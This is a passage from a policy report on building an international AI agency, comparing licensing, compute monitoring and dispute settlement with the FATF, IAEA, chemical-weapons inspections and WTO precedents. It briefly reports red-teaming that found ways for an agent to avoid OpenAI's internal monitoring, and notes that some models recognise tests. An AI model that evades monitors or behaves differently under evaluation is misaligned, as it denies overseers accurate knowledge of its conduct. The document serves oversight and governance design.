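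The FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on either list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A list of countries with weak AI regulation would therefore be most useful for stopping developers from moving to small states with lax rules. It would probably do little to change policy in the United States or China.

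### Standards available in 2026

By 2026 several organisations had written parts of what the agency would need. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI. A company that follows it must assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct failures, and independent auditors can certify that it does. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those auditors. American and Chinese standards bodies both take part in this work, which is an advantage. But a company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model, because the standard does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous.

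The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to a licensing standard. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and EU law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them. Developers that sign must assess several risks before release, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code lets each developer define the level of risk it will accept, a decision the CIGI design gives to the council.

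Governments have also begun to agree on how to test models. In 2024 their institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By mid-2025 they had run three joint exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods.

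AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define exactly which ability they are measuring and to compare automatic grades with human judgments on a sample. It also explains how to elicit a model's best performance, which matters for licensing because poor prompting may make a dangerous model look harmless.

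The guidance would help two regulators get comparable results from the same model, but it does not cover how to interpret those results, so a regulator would need other criteria for deciding when to refuse a licence. It also does not cover testing AI agents or trying to break a model's safeguards. The network plans to work on agents next.

China is not a member, so its government may not accept the network's methods. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, wrote in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The agency in the CIGI design could adopt the network's test methods more easily if Chinese scientists first tried them on Chinese models and published the results.

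### Slow rules and large companies

Critics of licensing argue that standards are out of date by the time they apply, and they can find good evidence in aviation. In 2025 ICAO asked states to comment on a proposal to make air traffic flow management a mandatory service, with a target date of November 2030. Airlines also complain about delay. Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly* describes how the long wait for new aircraft equipment leads to exemptions and differences between countries. AI standards are already behind in one respect, since the network's first guidance does not cover agents.

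As a partial solution, ICAO's 2013 paper suggests keeping the standards broad and stable and putting the technical details in separate documents. An AI standard could require developers to show that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The agency could then change the list of approved tests every few months without asking governments to vote again.

This approach has drawbacks. ICAO found that states had trouble interpreting standards that set a result without saying how to achieve it. States also struggled so much with frequent changes that one paper proposed amending each set of standards at most once a year. An AI agency would have to change its standards faster than many regulators could follow. It could require only the countries with frontier developers to keep up with every change, and run the newest tests itself for the others.

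Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would add half a percent to a $1 billion training budget and 50 percent to a $10 million one. A low compute threshold, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Trager and colleagues suggested, would make this worse because many small developers would need licences. DeepSeek-R1 was well above that threshold, although its developer said the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million.

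Large companies may also try to shape the standards in their favour. Two of the twelve people who wrote the proposal to certify states worked for Microsoft, which could easily afford the licences. The Forest Stewardship Council guards against this by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic groups with equal voting power, so businesses cannot pass a rule alone.

The agency could lower the cost for smaller companies by charging fees in proportion to training compute and using the money to pay for tests. A company that adapted a licensed model could test only what it had changed. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because their models can be as dangerous as those of large companies.

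## How the agency would monitor compliance, compared with the IAEA

A government could license its AI companies but let them ignore the standards, or it could run a secret AI project. In the CIGI design, the agency would have to discover such cheating, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues say little about how. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have this kind of detection in mind. The IAEA's safeguards combine accounting, inspection and analysis to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

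### How nuclear safeguards work

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of its nuclear material. The state first declares how much material it has, in what form and where. It also sends the IAEA the design of each plant, and must start doing so for a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. The IAEA uses the design to work out how material could leave the plant unnoticed and where to measure the material.

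Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They check whether the plant matches its declared design and whether anyone has misused it, according to a tutorial from NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. They also review the operator's records, count items, measure some of them with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

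The accounting works like a warehouse's inventory. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 320 kg left. Inspectors call any shortfall "material unaccounted for". Small shortfalls are normal because no measurement is exact, but at a very large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Cameras, seals and samples partly make up for this measurement error.

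The IAEA glossary of safeguards terms lists several ways a state could cheat, including falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors visit. Analysing samples is a good defence against false records. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but in 1992 the IAEA's laboratory analysis showed that it had done so several times.

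The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time", or how long a well-prepared state would need to turn that material into metal weapon parts. It uses this estimate to set its "timeliness goals" for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
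|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

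Under IAEA guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two match poorly for metal, because a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month detection deadline.

### Looking for undeclared material

Safeguards originally concentrated on material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting regular inspections at its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the voluntary Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report much more, including research, uranium mining and the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can also visit additional places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces there for traces of nuclear work.

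If a state has accepted both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then carry out fewer routine checks in that state. According to the IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. About 140 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The EU calls these protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material.

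The IAEA does all this with modest resources. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. An IAEA bulletin from about 2022 puts the safeguards staff at around 870, including some 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39 percent of the IAEA's operating budget.

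The IAEA's finances are under strain. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, pointed out that the 2027 budget is not adjusted for inflation and so amounts to another cut of 3.8 percent. The EU warned that members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's dues. An AI agency with the same funding rules would depend heavily on a few of the states it inspected.

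Inspectors also depend on access. The UK government (2026) and three allies noted that the IAEA could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material in Iran that it had been unable to check, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger tool for finding secret sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can cover sensitive equipment and papers.

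No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request is a public accusation, and the government making it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. It might also have to reveal how its spies learned about the site, and the accused state could retaliate with a request of its own. A guilty state would have more than four days to clean up. Governments have therefore preferred private talks and other kinds of investigation, such as the fact-finding missions to Syria. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but this is hard to prove because the procedure has never been used. Its long disuse also makes a first request seem more hostile.

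The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues borrows this tool for AI and improves it in one way. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile inspect people and vehicles leaving it. An operator could delete files in that time but could hardly remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. However, the draft reverses the voting rule by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. It also limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country and requires both the accuser and the accused to accept the inspectors.

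### Where the nuclear analogy holds

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) answers the main criticisms of the analogy with the IAEA. Critics say that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they agreed about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield expected tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. The evidence is now much better, as AISI's Zero Energy results show, but the United States and China still have not agreed on a limit.

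Other critics say the IAEA has failed. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. These cases mainly show that inspectors cannot stop a state that refuses to join the treaty or decides to leave it, and are weaker evidence against the IAEA's detection methods.

The most important criticism is that AI is software, while nuclear material is physical. Belfield replies that training a model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, even if the finished model is intangible. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. AI chips also have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making the chips, while between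 6 and 59 companies make each item covered by nuclear export controls.

This is a good argument for monitoring chips, and nearly all the proposals do so. But chips differ from plutonium in ways that make an inspector's job harder:

- A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can find every copy. Monitoring chips can reveal that someone is training a model but not who has it afterwards.
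- Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 20 years as today. Developers get more out of a given amount of computing every year.
- Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Computing leaves no such residue, only records that the operator can delete or falsify.
- Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel needs much less enrichment than a bomb. The same AI chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

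### How long a secret training run would take

The number of chips in a data centre limits how much training it can do. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic sustained rate is about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. For 100,000 chips, the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, is:

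10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips, training would take about 289 days. Nvidia's newer B200 is faster, performing up to about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 B200s would need about 13 days and 10,000 would need about 129. Training partly in an 8-bit format could cut these times by up to half.

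A lower limit also shortens the time available to detect a run. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would reach in seven hours, 10,000 in about three days, and 1,000 in 29 days. An inspector who came once a month, as the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium implies, would have many chances to catch a 10^26 run on 10,000 H100s but could easily miss a 10^24 run on the same chips. A low limit therefore requires continuous monitoring.

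It also requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million in 2025. A company or a small state could afford them, and might break the 10^24 limit within a month without anyone noticing.

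A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. The next table starts with a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and applies the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the 2025 draft assumes.

| Years later | Compute for the same capability | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 129 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 96 days | 43 days |
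| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 days | 14 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 days | 5 days |

After one year, a developer could train an equally capable model using compute well below the 10^26 threshold. The agency could lower the threshold threefold each year, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. The 2025 draft would monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. After three years of such progress, the equivalent limit would be less than one H100, and the agency would have to monitor some people's home computers. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. For this reason, their draft restricts research as well as chips.

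### Methods and their readiness

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the factory to its destruction. Belfield suggests starting with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could then check a random selection of chips. If a chip was missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, so every company would have a reason to vet its buyers.

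Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, look for signs of tampering, and measure electricity use and network traffic. They could also check how the chips are wired together. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections are of little use for large-scale training.

The agency would check workloads by asking the operator to report what its chips had done and comparing the reports with the chips' capacity. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations at a realistic rate. If the reported jobs added up to only 7 × 10^24, the operator would have to explain the remaining 3 × 10^24, much as the operator of a nuclear plant has to explain missing plutonium. Electricity records would help to check any claim that the chips had been idle.

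Inspectors could also pick parts of a reported job at random and run them again. If an operator had faked 5 percent of the parts, re-running 60 randomly chosen parts would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Thousands of chips working together do not always produce the same result twice, so the agency would have to tell harmless differences from fraud.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in December 2026 |
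|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds large numbers of chips, and where | Governments could start soon, but older and smuggled chips would be hard to trace |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present, and how the operator has connected them | Possible with inspectors on site, but no international body does it |
| Workload checks | Whether the chips did what the operator reported | Mostly at the research stage |
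| Security features built into chips | A chip's location, and whether anyone has tampered with it or misused it | Simple versions exist; versions that could resist a government are probably years away |
| Model evaluation | What a finished model can do | In regular use by national institutes, though some models recognise tests |

Features built into chips could eventually replace many inspectors. One proposed feature measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip 8,000 km farther away than its owner claims must take at least an extra twentieth of a second to reply. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let customers track their own chips. That may help against smuggling, but a government that wanted to cheat could choose not to install it. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that features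 secure against a capable state were two to five years away.

All these methods except model evaluation mainly detect training. The low cost of the Zero Energy attacks suggests that a criminal with stolen weights could do harm with only a few chips, far too few for a chip register to detect.

### Monitoring in the 2025 draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. Within 120 days, each state would move all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' type, number and location. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

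The technical body would monitor the factories too, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared data centres, states would accept continuous checks by inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment. If these checks could not rule out forbidden work on some chips, the operator would have to switch those chips off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator, which is sensible when a forbidden run could take only hours.

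American and Chinese officials could enforce the limits on research by interviewing scientists, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. States would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Informants may be the best defence against small secret projects, which would use too few chips and buildings to be easily detected.

Monitoring under the draft would take far more staff than nuclear safeguards do. To keep two inspectors at a data centre day and night, the agency would need about ten people to cover shifts and leave. The IAEA's 275 or so regular inspectors could therefore staff fewer than 30 data centres. The draft would require states to concentrate their chips at fewer sites, but even a few hundred sites would need thousands of inspectors. Governments could afford them, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion in 2025, many times the IAEA's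 yearly budget for nuclear verification, but finding enough people with the right skills would be harder.

### Five phases towards an International AI Agency

Belfield proposes a slower route, in a paper from 2024 that appeared online in July 2025. It would end in an International AI Agency that sets standards, monitors compliance and, like the IAEA, helps members to use the technology. The route has five phases:

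1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build up their international network, share data and test models together.
3. Governments agree on common safety standards at the regular AI summits.
4. The institutes or a new body check whether companies keep their promises, and try out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors run trial audits at the largest data centres.

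By December 2026 governments had completed the first phase and part of the second. The network had run joint tests and published its first guidance. The third phase had gone badly. In Seoul in 2024, governments planned to decide by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which levels of risk were too severe. They agreed on none there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Non-profits were doing some of the checking in the fourth phase, but no international body had begun the fifth.

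Belfield finds some comfort in the IAEA's history. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have its model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An AI agency may not have that much time. At the rate of progress in the table above, after ten years a 10^26 threshold would allow models that would have needed almost 60,000 times as much compute at the start.

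To make states join, Belfield would combine the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a stockpile would not protect a state for long. Belfield expects the agency to consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of mutual distrust, American export controls and fears of spying. It could still get most other countries to comply. But it would not inspect China, the state that the United States most wants to check, and it would give China more reason to build its own chip industry.

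### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two companies went further than governments in autumn 2026 by letting outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

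People with inside access can find problems that counting chips would not reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

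These evaluators have deeper access than an IAEA inspector but much weaker rights. An inspector enters a plant under a treaty, and a state that refuses entry breaks its obligations. The evaluators enter only at the company's invitation, and a company with something to hide could decline to invite anyone. They also study how safely the company works, not whether it has declared all its computing, and they have no access to its rivals or to governments' own projects.

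An agency could use both inspectors at data centres, to measure how much computing is done, and resident evaluators at companies, to find out what the computing is for. The US government already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. An AI treaty could require every licensed frontier developer to accept evaluators the agency chooses and pays.

### Secrecy, military use and intrusion

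Companies would resist many of these checks. In the 1990s the American drug industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectorate. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors look only at the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering, without seeing the model. That would protect secrets well but reveal little about what a company was training.

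The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues goes to the other extreme, requiring developers to show the technical body all their code and data before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could not take files away, and the body would have to protect commercial secrets, as the IAEA must. But it would also have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a Japanese or French company would have to trust the governments of its two strongest foreign competitors with its methods. Other countries would be more willing to join if the body could keep their companies' methods from both governments.

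The register would also be sensitive because a complete list of a country's AI data centres would be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say that concentrating chips would make it easier to disable them if a state broke the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites under a 1991 treaty, so rivals can accept this risk. But each already knew a good deal about the other's missiles, and neither country's economy depended on them.

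The IAEA is weakest as a model for monitoring military use, because it does not inspect the arsenals of nuclear-armed states. An AI agency would have to monitor the states with the most advanced military AI, including their armed forces, because a government could otherwise move a forbidden project to a military base. The 2025 draft would allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. This might satisfy military leaders, but rival states would be less sure of what was happening there.

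Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent than the IAEA for monitoring military data centres. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could watch the gates of a former missile factory on the other's territory for 13 years and check large vehicles as they left, but neither had to let inspectors roam the factory itself. Similar checks on the power, cooling and network cables of a military data centre could reveal a very large training run, but a small one could look like ordinary work.

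Ordinary people would also lose some privacy. Checking workloads at a commercial data centre could expose customers' files, so inspectors would need methods that reveal the type of computing without its content. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and governments would track many of these people's jobs. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to track its critics. These risks are a good reason to concentrate on large clusters for as long as possible, because monitoring becomes more intrusive as the agency looks for smaller ones.

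## How disputes would be adjudicated

The agency's monitoring would lead to accusations, some of them wrong. Governments would deny some of the correct ones and disagree about what the treaty means. The adjudicator in the CIGI design would decide such disputes, but writers on AI have developed this function less than the other three. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models, none of which is a court. A few of the proposals have a judicial part. The lawyer Paul Nemitz suggested a court like the one for the law of the sea, and the policy researcher Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez suggested an arbitration board that would hear complaints from states and AI developers.

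Other plans are just as brief about disputes. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a source of lessons on settling them. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes a body that could remove a company from a register of approved AI services. The plan includes "appeal rights for stakeholders" but does not say who would hear appeals. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on its Conference of the Parties to help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes, as ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) notes. Designers of an AI court therefore have to learn mainly from trade, aviation and the law of the sea.

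### Four kinds of dispute

Cass-Beggs and colleagues assign liability cases and disputes between states to the adjudicator. Their design would also produce disputes between states and the agency, and between companies and regulators.

| Dispute | Who could sue whom | Law | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty means | One state against another | The treaty, and the general rules for interpreting treaties | A ruling on what the treaty requires, and an order to stop any breach |
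| A finding or risk rating | A state against the agency or the commission | The treaty, and that body's own procedures | The adjudicator cancels the decision or sends it back |
| A licence | A company against the regulator that refused or withdrew it | National law that applies the common standards | A new decision, sometimes with compensation |
| Cross-border harm | A victim against a developer, or the victim's state against the developer's state | National liability law; between states, the duty to take reasonable care | Money, and an order to prevent more harm |

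States can disagree about the treaty in good faith. Suppose it bans training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A company trains one with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and, a year later, trains the same model further with 3 × 10^23. Another government adds the two runs, gets 1.2 × 10^24, and considers the treaty breached. The company's own government counts the runs separately and considers both lawful. Without a judge, each government would keep applying its own reading.

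Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can take most disputes to three arbitrators, but it cannot challenge a finding by the Board of Governors that the IAEA is unable to rule out diversion of nuclear material. This rule stops a guilty state from using arbitration to delay a response. Copying it for AI would be riskier, because an AI agency would be using new methods and would probably make more mistakes.

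A company that lost its licence would normally challenge the decision in its national courts. But the CIGI agency would itself license companies in countries without an accredited regulator, and national courts usually cannot hear claims against an international organisation. Leaving these companies without an appeal could weaken the whole system, because courts might refuse to enforce the agency's decisions. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down an EU freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN list of terrorism suspects, because he had no fair chance to contest the evidence.

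Foreign companies can also use investment treaties to claim compensation from a government before arbitrators. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought such a claim against Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets in 2010. It lost in 2016, partly because the World Health Organization supported the rules. An AI treaty could bar these claims where a regulator had correctly applied the common standards.

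Claims for cross-border harm have the oldest precedent. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, near the border, damaged farms in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000, and a tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 and set limits on the smelter's emissions in 1941. The tribunal knew where the fumes came from, but if criminals used an AI model to attack a foreign hospital, the hospital might have to show which model they used and that they could not have carried out the attack without it.

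A treaty can make such claims easier through strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid half of that in 1981. Strict liability for AI would end the argument over whether a developer had been careless, but the victim would still have to prove that the AI caused the damage.

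### A judge who only recommends

There is a case for having the adjudicator only recommend penalties and the council decide them, as in the CIGI design. Penalising a major power is a political act with political risks, and a court that ordered penalties nobody carried out would soon lose its authority. But a government that expects its allies to block any penalty has less reason to fear a finding against it.

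Trade law offers one way to stop a losing government from blocking a ruling. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. The European Community did this in 1993 and 1994, after two panels ruled against its restrictions on banana imports. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995. Its judges still only make recommendations to the members, but a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. When the Community lost again over bananas in 1997, it could not block the ruling.

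An AI treaty could use a milder version, in which the adjudicator's recommended penalty would take effect unless two thirds of the council rejected it. In the hypothetical council of 36 states, the guilty state would need 24 votes to escape the penalty. If the penalty instead needed a two-thirds vote to pass, 13 states could block it.

The treaty could also make the adjudicator's finding of a breach final as soon as it is issued, leaving the council to choose only the response. It should stop the council from changing the law that applies to a case already under way, because a majority could otherwise clear an ally by rewriting the rule.

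### How WTO panels work

A WTO dispute begins with talks between the two governments. If the talks don't settle it within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three people. The other government can block the first request but not the second. Brazil's dispute with the United States had reached the first request by 24 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused to accept a panel on its extra duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods.

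The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and can consult experts. It is supposed to report within nine months but usually takes longer. Until 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

A government that loses must change the offending rule, usually within 15 months. It does not have to pay for the harm the rule did in the meantime, and faces trade penalties only if it still refuses to comply. This remedy would suit an AI dispute over a licensing standard but not one over a secret training run, because the guilty state would keep the model and promise not to do it again. For that case, the adjudicator would need the power to order the state to hand over or delete the weights, although inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained.

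Powerful WTO members have often had to defend themselves. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counted 327 disputes against four major powers between 1995 and September 2025: 165 against the United States, 98 against the EU, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. The United States and the EU brought about two thirds of the cases against China. Governments tend to sue only when the industry concerned is well organised and the expected gain exceeds the cost, so poorer members sue less. An AI court that relied on states to bring cases would probably miss many breaches that hurt only small countries, so the standards agency should be able to bring cases too.

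### How judges reviewed the science in the Hormones dispute

An adjudicator of AI disputes would have to review risk ratings without having more scientific expertise than the people who made them. WTO judges faced this problem in the Hormones dispute. In 1996 the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Because the ban was stricter than the Codex food standards, the panel required the Europeans to justify it.

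The WTO Appellate Body reversed that point in 1998, holding that the complaining government must present enough evidence of a breach before the other side has to answer. A government that chooses stricter protection than the international standard does not take on a special burden of proof, because such a burden could amount to "a penalty" for its choice. The judges also held that a government may rely on a minority scientific view if it comes from a respected source. The Europeans still lost, because the studies they cited dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general and not with residues in meat. In 1999 the United States and Canada won permission to impose 100 percent duties on European goods worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*.

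The Europeans then commissioned new research. In 2003 they banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, saying the evidence on those five was insufficient. The North Americans kept their duties in place, which led to a second case. The new panel would call the older science insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence overturned basic knowledge. In 2008 the Appellate Body found this too strict, since new evidence need only cast real doubt on the earlier assessment. As the WTO (2008) reported, the Europeans took the ruling to mean that panels should check an assessment for coherent reasoning and respectable evidence, rather than redo it or choose the best science.

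The same judges objected to two of the panel's scientific advisers because both had worked on the disputed assessments of the hormones by JECFA, the food additives committee. Neither side won, because the Appellate Body could not decide from the record whether the new ban was lawful. Under a deal made in 2009, 13 years after the first complaint, the Europeans kept their ban and let in more hormone-free beef.

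The test of coherent reasoning and respectable evidence would work well for the commission's ratings. Suppose the commission gave an American model a high risk rating because of a hacking test like AISI's Zero Energy, and the United States objected that the test network had no human defenders. The adjudicator would only have to decide whether the commission had considered the lack of defenders and given a sensible reason for its conclusion, not how dangerous the model was. If the commission had failed to do either, the adjudicator would send the rating back, perhaps with a deadline of a few weeks.

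The CIGI design's rule of relying on the most cautious reasonable estimate would make such challenges hard to win, because a single respectable but alarming study could justify a high rating. Most cases would then depend on what counts as reasonable. The adjudicator would also need its own scientific advisers, because the commission's scientists, like the two from JECFA, could not fairly advise on a challenge to their own work.

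### An appeal court with no judges

The WTO's members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, under presidents of both parties. The number of judges fell below the required three in December 2019, and the last one left in November 2020. The EU (2026) told members in June that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage ruling since 11 December 2019.

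At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, the group's 102nd attempt. The WTO reports that the United States refused again, arguing that the judges had invented new rights and duties. In October, the United States had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from ever becoming binding by appealing to the empty court. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the United States appealed a January 2026 panel ruling that tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act broke trade rules by favouring American-made parts.

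Some WTO members have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they agree to send appeals to arbitrators. The *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one, and includes China but not the United States. In July 2025, 90 days after the appeal, MPIA arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over how Chinese courts handle patents. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and call the arrangement a stop-gap.

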